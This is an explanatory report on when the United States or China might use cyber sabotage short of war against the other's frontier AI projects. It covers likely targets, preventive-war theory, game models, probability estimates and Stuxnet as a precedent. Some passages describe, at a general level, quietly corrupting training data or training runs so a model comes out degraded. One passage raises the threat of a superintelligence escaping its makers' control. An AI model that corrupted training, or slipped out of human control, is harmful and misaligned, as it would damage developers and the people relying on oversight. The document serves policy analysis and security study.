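# When might a state sabotage a rival's AI development by cyber means short of war?

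## What counts as sabotaging an AI project short of war?

Cyber sabotage means using access to a computer system to damage, degrade or delay what that system does. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz and came to light in 2010. Frontier AI projects, which are private or state-run efforts to build the most capable AI systems of their time, are a newer and so far mostly theoretical target. The United States and China both expect such systems to bring economic and military power, so either might one day find it easier to slow the other's progress than to develop AI faster itself.

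The idea reached a wide audience in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of an AI data company). The paper argued that states would sabotage one another's AI projects rather than let a rival use one to dominate them. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), advised the US government to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks.

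### Espionage, sabotage and armed attack

Cyber espionage is entering a computer system to copy information without altering how the system works. An intelligence service commits espionage if it breaks into an American AI company and copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. The company still has its model and may not learn of the theft for years. If the intruders use the same access to corrupt a model during training, they commit sabotage. A missile strike that destroys the building where the training takes place is an armed attack, the gravest use of force, which gives the victim a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

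An act is short of war when it is hostile but neither side treats it as the start of armed conflict. Whether an act qualifies therefore depends partly on how the victim reacts, so it can't be determined in advance from the technique alone.

Sources differ on how sharply to separate theft from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues, in their ranking of hostile acts against AI projects, put the theft of weights on the same level as hidden attacks on training. Theft can harm the victim as well, since a company that loses its weights may lose its lead even though nothing has broken. But theft speeds up the thief while sabotage slows down the victim, and a government may want only one of these effects. CNAS treats the two separately. Besides the exercise on stopping China, it recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology in case China develops it first.

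Several actions taken or alleged between the two countries resemble sabotage but fall outside the definition. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models on an industrial scale, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Distilling means asking a model questions in bulk and training another model on the answers. China called the accusation unfounded. If true, this is a form of copying, and it leaves the American models working as well as before. American export controls on advanced chips do delay Chinese projects, but openly and by law. A June 2026 policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) describes allegations by OpenAI and some members of Congress that China-linked accounts and propagandists have been stirring up American opposition to new data centres. If it worked,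 this could delay an AI project by months without anyone interfering with the project's computers.

A covert operation hides its sponsor, while a clandestine operation is meant to escape the victim's notice, though writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably. In a covert operation, a data centre may visibly shut down or files may vanish, but the victim cannot prove who did it. In a clandestine one, the company finishes its training, gets a disappointing model and blames its own engineers. When Hendrycks and colleagues write of "covert sabotage" they mostly mean the clandestine sort, since their main example is hackers who quietly degrade training until the finished AI performs poorly. They point out that training is hard to predict even when nobody interferes, which makes an intruder harder to detect. An operation can also change from one kind to the other. Stuxnet was clandestine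 while the Iranians took the broken centrifuges for a technical problem, and became covert once researchers had found the code and no government would admit responsibility.

### What an outsider could reach

Training the most advanced AI models takes huge clusters of specialised chips in data centres that, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* explains, consume vast amounts of electricity and need elaborate cooling. Hendrycks and colleagues list chip factories among the places where an insider could tamper, so the chips are vulnerable even before they reach a data centre. Once they are installed, an attack might make them fail more often than they should. This would hurt a Chinese company more, because it would have more trouble finding replacements. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues in *Why the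 US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that advanced chips and memory are what hold Chinese developers back.

Some of a project's chips may be in other countries. Chinese developers have been renting computing capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026), though Washington has recently tightened the rules on such rentals. Anyone who interfered with these machines would be operating inside a third country that has no part in the dispute.

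Power and cooling are the crudest targets. Computers visibly stop when they lose electricity, so whoever attacks a nearby power plant can hide their identity but can hardly hide the attack. The harm ends when the operators restart the plant, unless the attack ruined equipment that a supplier has to replace.

Attackers can reach an AI project through the companies that supply its training data. *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, reports that in 2026 hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. The theft was part of a wave of attacks on software that AI companies share. In some of these attacks, hackers also left backdoors, hidden means of re-entry, on developers' computers. Google attributed one of the largest attacks to a group with links to North Korea. The Mercor hackers are only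 reported to have stolen data, but an outsider who can copy a supplier's files may also be able to alter them, and a model trained on altered data may learn the wrong things.

A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from its data. Developers now spend much of their computing on post-training, the further training that follows a model's first pass through a mass of general text. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing went from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while the initial phase's share fell from 67% to 7%. Much writing on sabotage still assumes a single enormous run, which was roughly accurate until recently. Now there is probably no single moment when a saboteur could ruin the whole project, though there may be more places to do damage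 unnoticed.

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, from which they can restart the run. A crash by itself therefore loses only the computation since the last checkpoint. If an attacker also deleted the checkpoints, the developers would lose far more. If an attacker slowly corrupts the model instead, each new checkpoint preserves the damage along with the progress, and the engineers have to work out which copy was the last good one.

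Once a model is trained, its weights are the main target. Leading US companies mostly keep their weights secret, so a thief would gain a great deal from them. Many of China's best models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. After release, there is no need to steal these weights, and deleting the developer's copy would achieve nothing because many others exist. Sabotaging such a developer therefore makes sense only while it is still developing its next model.

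The remaining target is the staff, who have access to most of the above. An outsider can bribe or blackmail an employee, or break into the employee's phone. Hendrycks and colleagues claim, without testing it, that a single unknown flaw in an office chat program or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. People closer to the companies have been nearly as pessimistic. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a 2025 report for which several researchers said in interviews that security at frontier developers had improved but was still "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". That judgement is more than a year old. Developers also differ in how many employees an outsider could approach. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian. That gives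 a recruiter fewer openings and probably makes each employee harder to replace.

### The likely parties

The United States and China are each other's most likely target, and each could plausibly carry out an attack, though they would be attacking different kinds of targets. In the United States, private companies own most of the targets, from the models to the data centres. Company engineers would therefore be the first to see signs of sabotage, and the company would have some say in whether the government heard about it. The American Security Project, in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), notes that the data centre industry has no designation of its own as critical infrastructure, the status that triggers federal coordination on security.

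Chinese developers are companies too, but they work under closer state direction, though how close is disputed. The American agencies that accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of distillation said only that it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP, not that the government ordered it. Gul, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong ones in China. A government that wanted to hold back Chinese AI as a whole would therefore have to hit many targets.

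### The gap between American and Chinese models

The leading Chinese models are currently about seven or eight months behind the leading American ones. Sabotage that caused a year's delay could therefore change who is ahead, while a three-week delay hardly would.

The most careful 2026 estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones is in *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI gave each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and modelled the probability of a right answer as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), then measured a Chinese model's lag as the time since an American model of the same ability came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as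 well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. That difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times as high.

DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only two months. Most of the disagreement is over which tests to use. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, the scores were 44% and 78%. A developer can prepare for a public test, knowingly or not, so the unpublished one deserves more weight. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, so some caution is warranted, but it committed to its tests before it had the results.

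The most striking figure on the other side, from Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* (October 2026), has the same problem. It comes from a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on LiveBench benchmark scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for an Anthropic one. A couple of points near the top of one test are a poor guide to how long the lag is. Estimates in months have stayed fairly steady. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware cited a newer Epoch estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could increase the lag to nine months.

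Chinese models are also well behind in hacking, the skill most useful for sabotage. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The simulation had no defenders, so these results don't show how the models would perform against a guarded AI company.

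All of these figures compare models that developers have let others test. A saboteur would target models still in training, and outsiders can only guess how far apart those are.

### The public record

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a state sabotaging a rival's frontier AI project. As of late November 2026, no government seems to have admitted to it or openly accused another of it. The closest case of serious damage involved no foreign power, as far as anyone has shown. According to the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an engineer in Beijing deleted 89 terabytes of AI models and training data because he wanted the server space for himself. The loss crippled his company's research, and he went to prison. The OECD entry is a brief machine-written summary, so the details may be inaccurate, but it suggests how much harm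 one person with access can do.

The lack of publicly reported cases is weak evidence that no state has sabotaged an AI project. A clandestine operation that succeeds goes unreported, and a company that found an intruder in its training run might well prefer not to tell its investors. Without known cases, nobody has measured how long a real AI project takes to recover from state sabotage or watched a government decide how to respond. Analysts therefore have to rely on older campaigns such as Stuxnet, along with law, exercises and theory. The comparison with Stuxnet is loose in an important way, because an AI developer might be able to restore a damaged model from a backup, while Iran had to repair or replace its broken centrifuges.

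## What would give a state reason to sabotage a rival's AI project?

A government would have reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if it expected the project to make the rival much stronger, doubted that the rival would then restrain itself, and thought it could delay the project without too much expense or risk. Political scientists call this reasoning preventive because the state harms a rival now that it expects to be stronger and more dangerous later. Most of their work on it concerns war, much of it nuclear. The reasoning applies fairly well to AI, but sabotage is less expensive and risky than war and also achieves less, so some of the conclusions differ.

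### Why promises don't settle the matter

War is wasteful, so two states that could foresee its result should both prefer to agree on something like that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions and found essentially two reasons rational governments might still fail to reach it. They have incentives to misrepresent what they privately know about their own strength and resolve, and they sometimes can't commit themselves to keeping a bargain. He traced preventive war to the commitment problem rather than to the growth of a rival's power as such.

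An example with invented numbers illustrates the commitment problem. Two states dispute a territory that yields 10 units of wealth a year for ten years. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today. The winner would take everything, and the war would cost each side 10. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each state, so both would do better with an even split, worth 50 each. But if one state will become strong enough after the first year to win a war nine times out of ten, the weaker state could then expect only 0.1 × 90 − 10 = −1 from fighting over the remaining nine years, and would have to accept almost nothing. The most it can get from peace is about 10, the first year's entire yield, so it does better by fighting now, which is worth 40. The rising state would willingly promise an even split for all ten years, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was strong.

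*Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics discuss a much larger shift of this kind, brought about by artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to ASI and concludes that the commitment problem is the bigger worry. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney struggles to find a promise that the United States could make to China. American developers might build into their models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, along with a duty to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to check that the models in use followed the rule.

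Sabotage is a weaker solution to the commitment problem than war because it only postpones the shift in power. Winning a war may settle the dispute for good, but spoiling a training run leaves the rival intact, with the same ambitions and possibly a new grievance. The state would probably have to act again.

### Programmes that outsiders can't see well

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than economic growth. In their model, perfect visibility keeps the peace because a government considering such an investment knows that its adversary would attack before the investment took effect, and so doesn't invest. A government that can hide the investment may be tempted to finish in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its adversaries know this, so they may attack without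 conclusive evidence that a programme exists. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, study a similar problem over time, in which one state works towards nuclear weapons and another sees its progress only imperfectly. The watching state may grow more fearful simply because time passes.

Secrecy can make a state or company look more threatening than it is. Before the American invasion of 2003, Saddam Hussein had a reason to keep weapons inspectors out of Iraq, since his enemies could have used the inspectors' records of where his armaments were. But his secrecy made Iraq look like a rising power, though its pursuit of weapons of mass destruction was limited. An AI company that locks down its systems to prevent theft could give a foreign intelligence service a similarly exaggerated impression of its power.

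A large data centre is hard to hide, but nobody outside can tell how good the model inside it is. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from the research organisation RAND, argues that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Delaney adds that the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, so that China never had a clear moment to act.

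These are good objections to bombing a data centre, but they are weaker against sabotage because a mistake has less serious consequences. A government that launches missiles at a harmless project may start a war over nothing, whereas one that sabotages it by cyber means may lose some access to the rival's network and face no other consequences. A government could therefore act on evidence that it would consider far too weak to justify war. It may also have better evidence than an outside analyst would expect, since the access it needs for sabotage would let it examine the project first.

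Specialists disagree about whether a fast race would make such fears worse. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Kreps argues that the main danger lies in a long, uncertain period before AGI, when states misjudge one another's progress. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies that speed itself leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's point seems more relevant to sabotage, because a long period of uncertainty gives a frightened government more time to prepare an operation and more ambiguous reports to act on. But an AI race can be both fast and secretive, in which case a government would have to decide quickly on poor information.

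### When sabotage pays

The argument so far can be put as a rough test. Compared with doing nothing, sabotage pays if

rL > c + eK

where

- r is the cut in the chance of the feared outcome that the operation achieves
- L is the cost of that outcome to the state considering sabotage
- c is the cost of the operation, including any access and hacking tools that it uses up
- e is the chance that the victim exposes the state responsible
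- K is the cost of the retaliation that would follow exposure

The state expects sabotage to prevent rL of harm and to bring it losses of c + eK. The numbers below are invented and use an arbitrary scale on which the feared outcome normally does 100 units of harm.

| Case | r | L | c | e | K | rL | c + eK | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
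| Less effective operation | 0.03 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Exposure more likely | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | No |
| Less effective, but higher stakes | 0.03 | 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | Yes |

In the starting case, the operation is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of the feared outcome by more than four percentage points. That is harder to achieve when the outcome is unlikely to begin with. If a government thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival will end up dominating it, and expects sabotage to avert a fifth of that danger, the chance falls by five points (r = 0.05). If it puts the chance at only 5%, sabotage would have to remove the danger completely to achieve the same reduction. Sabotage could also increase the danger, making r negative, because a company that found an intruder might get more money and protection from its government and finish sooner than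 it otherwise would have.

A leader who fears for the survival of the state can set L so high that it justifies almost any operation. But that leader should also worry about K, because retaliation could grow into a war as damaging as the outcome the sabotage was meant to prevent. K is only 6 in the example because retaliation is assumed to stay limited.

The target can also change these quantities. Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project. The target can protect itself, which lowers r and raises c. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises K, though this has little effect if the attacker expects to stay hidden. It can also reassure the rival, for instance by opening its projects to inspection or sharing technology, which lowers L or makes restraint more attractive. Inspection might also help a saboteur,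 though, by revealing where things are.

### The other options

Sabotage may be better than doing nothing but worse than another option. In the starting case, its net gain is 5 − 4 = 1. A government that could gain 2 by stealing the rival's technology should do that instead, unless it can do both.

Racing is the most obvious alternative to sabotage. A RAND report on the race to AGI models the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the benefits of being first and the risks of moving fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a state determined to reach AGI first would also want to slow its competitors. Such a state might treat sabotage as part of racing. A state with too few chips to win would have a stronger motive to rely on sabotage alone. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because Russia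 can't otherwise compete in AI.

A state that is close behind its rival may prefer theft to sabotage. If China can keep copying American models, or can build its own soon after, the United States may never gain a dangerously large lead, and China has no need for sabotage. Delaney calls this fast-following and counts it among the main reasons China might hold back. But he also thinks a shortage of computing power might keep China behind even if it had the same models. A state that relies on theft has another reason to avoid sabotage, since it could lose its access if an operation alarmed the company it steals from.

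Export controls are mainly an American option, and Washington can tighten or loosen them. Tightening them leaves the United States with less to gain from sabotage, but it also gives China more reason to think it will fall behind permanently.

Negotiation could remove the motive on both sides. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. If either government exposed the other's sabotage during the talks, it would have grounds for walking out. But limited hostility might sometimes help diplomacy. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a theoretical article on rising and declining powers, presents a model in which a declining state uses "limited containment short of war". This gives a hostile rival less to gain by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, and the declining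 state has less reason to go to war. The argument fits open measures such as export controls best. A rival can't respond to containment it hasn't noticed, so a saboteur would learn little about the rival's intentions from undetected sabotage.

A state could also decide to live with whatever the rival builds. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets ahead. If such preparations worked, losing the race would be less damaging, so fewer acts of sabotage would be worth the risk.

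### What a government would have to believe

The strongest motive for sabotage is the belief that advanced AI will bring lasting dominance. Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. One route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and a small lead becomes a large one. Delaney thinks this could happen and could leave China nearly powerless.

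Fearon argues in his chapter of the 2025 collection that AGI would neither let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one blow nor give it a perfect defence against them. The attacker couldn't rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the opponent could use decoys or keep its command systems off any network. Even a state with a far richer economy and better conventional forces couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Delaney accepts much of this and expects that even an ambitious attempt to disable an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads usable. For two nuclear powers such as the United States and China, the argument should lower L considerably, but not to zero, because a state can keep its nuclear weapons and still lose its markets, allies or influence.

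AGI would not turn into power by itself, either. CNAS argues that a state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. Even a state that managed it might not stay ahead. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares the contest to a pentathlon in which the sprint to advanced AI is only one event, so a country could lose the sprint and still pull ahead later. If Jackson is right, a saboteur might use up its best access to a rival's systems on a part of the contest that turned out not to matter much.

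Mueller warns that a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm their country could still order a preventive attack. Good arguments that AI will not bring dominance therefore reduce the risk of sabotage only if they persuade leaders.

The government must also think that the rival is close to AGI. If AGI is 20 years away, the rival will have repaired any damage long before it matters, and the operation will have exposed a way into the rival's systems that might have been useful later. If AGI is a month away, there may be no time to prepare an operation. The motive is strongest in between, when the rival is close enough to alarm the government but can still be stopped. The current gap of seven or eight months between Chinese and American models suggests that both countries are near the frontier, but it doesn't show how close the frontier is to AGI.

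The delay also has to be useful to the state that causes it. Six extra months might let China catch up with the United States, or nearly double an American lead over China. Either country could also use the time to negotiate or prepare its defences. If it does none of these things, the same outcome arrives half a year later, and r is close to zero however well the operation went. How long a cyber operation could delay an AI project is a separate and difficult question.

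A government might also fear that its rival will lose control of its own system. Delaney points out that an ASI that escaped American control could disempower both China and the United States, which for China would be no better than American domination. This fear gives a state a reason to delay the rival even if it trusts the rival's intentions. Because the rival would suffer too, the two governments share an interest in preventing such an accident, which strengthens the case for talking first. The fear is also a reason for only some kinds of sabotage. Stopping a training run gains time, but secretly corrupting the model could make it less predictable and cause the accident the saboteur feared.

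### Why a low risk of war doesn't mean a low risk of sabotage

The most direct study of preventive action over AI is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examines three scenarios in which pressure for a preventive attack might arise. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

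The finding about monopolies goes against most discussion of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the name *Superintelligence Strategy* gives to deterrence by the threat of sabotage. In that discussion, the attacker is usually a follower who fears the leader. Burdette and Demelash suggest paying at least as much attention to a leader that already has AGI and attacks the runner-up. A likely reason is that the leader would have better means of attack and less to fear from retaliation, while the runner-up would be attacking an opponent that was quickly getting stronger.

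*Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025), quotes the four variables in the RAND version: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first mover's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, there is less pressure to attack because a state that is behind has time to catch up.

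Burdette and Demelash wrote about military attack, and their variables take different values for cyber sabotage. A smaller expected shift in power can be enough, because a state that would never start a war over a moderate loss of influence might approve an operation that it expects to keep secret. Sabotage is probably less effective than bombing, since an AI developer can restore a model from a backup but not a bombed building. The downsides for the attacker are also much smaller, at least while the operation stays hidden. The belief that conflict is inevitable matters less too, because a leader usually has to think that war is coming anyway before choosing to start one, but needs only a general distrust of the rival to approve covert sabotage.

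Their low estimate for war is therefore compatible with a much higher chance of sabotage. A low chance of war may even make sabotage more likely, since a government that has ruled out war but still fears its rival will look for something milder. They recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. This would work well against missiles, but less well against an intruder in software that all the sites share.

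### Would China act?

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for MAIM into three premises and puts a number on each. He assumes that the United States leads and China must decide whether to interfere, but notes that the roles could be reversed.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops ASI | about 70% |
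| If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplied together, these give about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months through an American retreat. The first two alone give 42%, which is closer to the question here but still isn't an estimate for cyber sabotage. His list of possible actions runs from cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, through unattributed physical damage and the assassination of researchers, to missiles and nuclear weapons. The 42% would include a missile strike that caused a year's delay but not a cyber operation that caused three months' delay. He thinks China is much more likely to use the milder methods, so on his assumptions the chance that it would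 at least try cyber sabotage could be well above 42%.

The numbers are Delaney's own judgement, not based on a record of similar cases, and his reasons are more useful. The main reason to expect China to act is that states will take large risks to protect their sovereignty, and the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that it saw as challenging its interests. The main reason to doubt it is fear of escalation. Delaney also thinks that a government might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. This is a strong reason to doubt that China would launch missile strikes on American soil, which would break with everything the two countries have done to each other so far, but a weaker reason to doubt cyberattacks, which he acknowledges are already normal. He adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries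 were already fighting over Taiwan.

Delaney's first premise may be the weakest. He thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they remain sceptical, China could miss the moment to act, unless they are right and there is no superintelligence to act against. He also notes that an American government with a decisive advantage might leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from growth and could put American cities at risk. The sovereignty argument suggests that Chinese leaders' mistrust would outweigh that hope.

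### A game in which both sides sabotage

Two rival states might each have reason to sabotage the other's AI project even though both would be better off if neither did. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma that the United States and China play once. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing course alone.

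Whether a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the order of its payoffs rather than their exact size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 in a related game about racing. The same numbers can illustrate sabotage, though they are not Root's figures.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 for each | United States 0, China 4 |
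| **United States sabotages** | United States 4, China 0 | 2 for each |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. Sabotage is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

The result assumes that a state gains by sabotaging a rival that leaves it alone, which in the earlier test means that rL is greater than c + eK. If exposure is likely enough or retaliation harsh enough, the payoff for such sabotage might drop from 4 to below 3. The game then becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each state's best response is to do what the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, similarly treats building nuclear weapons as a Prisoner's Dilemma and using them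 as a Stag Hunt, given its assumptions. In a Stag Hunt, two governments that trusted each other could both hold back without a treaty to force them.

Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate. Suppose each side holds back until the other sabotages, then sabotages in every later round, and let δ be the weight each gives to the next round relative to the present one. With the payoffs in the table, holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and sabotaging now is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more. A government that expects its rival to win permanent dominance soon may think that few rounds are left, so its δ is low and restraint fails.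 The calculation also assumes that each side can tell when the other has sabotaged it, which is far from certain in cyber operations.

The last version of Root's model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, proliferation and misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend). These shared dangers can create conditions for cooperation. This fits the earlier point about loss of control, since a government that fears the technology itself more also stands to gain more from a joint slowdown. But a model with only two players is a large simplification, because private companies make many of the decisions on the American side.

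### How the motive changes as AGI approaches

CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases, which help show who would have a motive for sabotage and when. In the first, both states pursue AGI, which is roughly the present situation if both are pursuing it at all. Sabotage has limited value then, because the victim has time to recover and the saboteur can't be sure which project matters. Spying is more useful, and it can help prepare for later sabotage.

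In the second phase, one state is close to building AGI. The other state's fear should be greatest now, and Fearon's commitment problem is most severe, because the leader will soon be much stronger and could then break any promise it makes today. In the third phase, one state has AGI and the other doesn't. The motive for sabotage may now shift to the leader, as Burdette and Demelash suggest, while the follower has more to gain from theft. Once both have AGI, neither can hope to preserve a monopoly. They might still sabotage each other, but for the same reasons that other military rivals do.

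CNAS warns that the phases may blur if AGI doesn't arrive as a single, observable event. A government might then believe for years that its rival was about to build AGI, or find out only afterwards that it had. Jacob Stokes, of the same think tank, wants American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify action against Chinese data centres.

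It is unclear whether Beijing is trying to build AGI the way American companies are. CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but China's AI community doesn't organise itself around the goal as Silicon Valley does, and may never do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether any rival is racing, and argue that a country's own behaviour can influence whether its rivals race.

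If Beijing mainly wants useful AI for its factories and public services, China and the United States have less reason to fear each other's lead in AGI. American sabotage would then cost China money without averting much danger. It might also convince Chinese leaders that the United States considers AGI worth fighting over, and that they should build it themselves.

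## How much delay could cyber sabotage buy?

A single cyber operation against a well-run AI project would probably delay it by weeks rather than years. This estimate is inferred from older sabotage campaigns and simple arithmetic, because there is no public case to measure. The delay could be much longer if the developers didn't notice the sabotage until training was over, or if the attacker destroyed something they couldn't quickly replace.

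### Stuxnet

The centrifuges at Natanz enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iran's model, the IR-1, often broke even without sabotage. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected the plant, said up to 10% normally failed each year, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010).

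Stuxnet added to these failures by changing the speed of the motors. One version of the attack drove them for 15 minutes towards a speed at which the rotors would fly apart. It then let the plant run normally for about 27 days before slowing the motors for 50 minutes. It also switched off the operators' warnings. Aanonsen recounts in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025) that the control room displayed old readings from normal operation, and that the managers blamed the damage on human error.

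In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, out of a peak of 8,692. Most of the visible trouble was in one section of the plant, where 12 groups of centrifuges were enriching uranium in June 2009 and only six in November. By the following February, Iran had disconnected 11 of that section's 18 groups. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could explain this, and noted that the speeds in its code closely matched those of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges. But they couldn't confirm that Natanz used the kind of motor controllers Stuxnet attacked, and they didn't rule out bad manufacturing as the cause.

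Stuxnet stayed hidden for at least two and a half years. An earlier version was apparently active by late 2007, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013), and Lindsay's 2013 article on the limits of cyber warfare dates the first public notice of Stuxnet to 12 July 2010. The earlier version interfered with only a third of the centrifuge groups in a section, which could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious. A coding error contributed to Stuxnet's discovery by letting it spread to computers outside Iran, where security experts found it, according to *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025).

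Estimates of the resulting delay differ by a factor of about ten. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) puts it at less than three months. O'Reilly's *Strategic Cyber Effects* cites former CIA director Michael Hayden's estimate of two to three years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of any impact inconclusive and suggests that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran.

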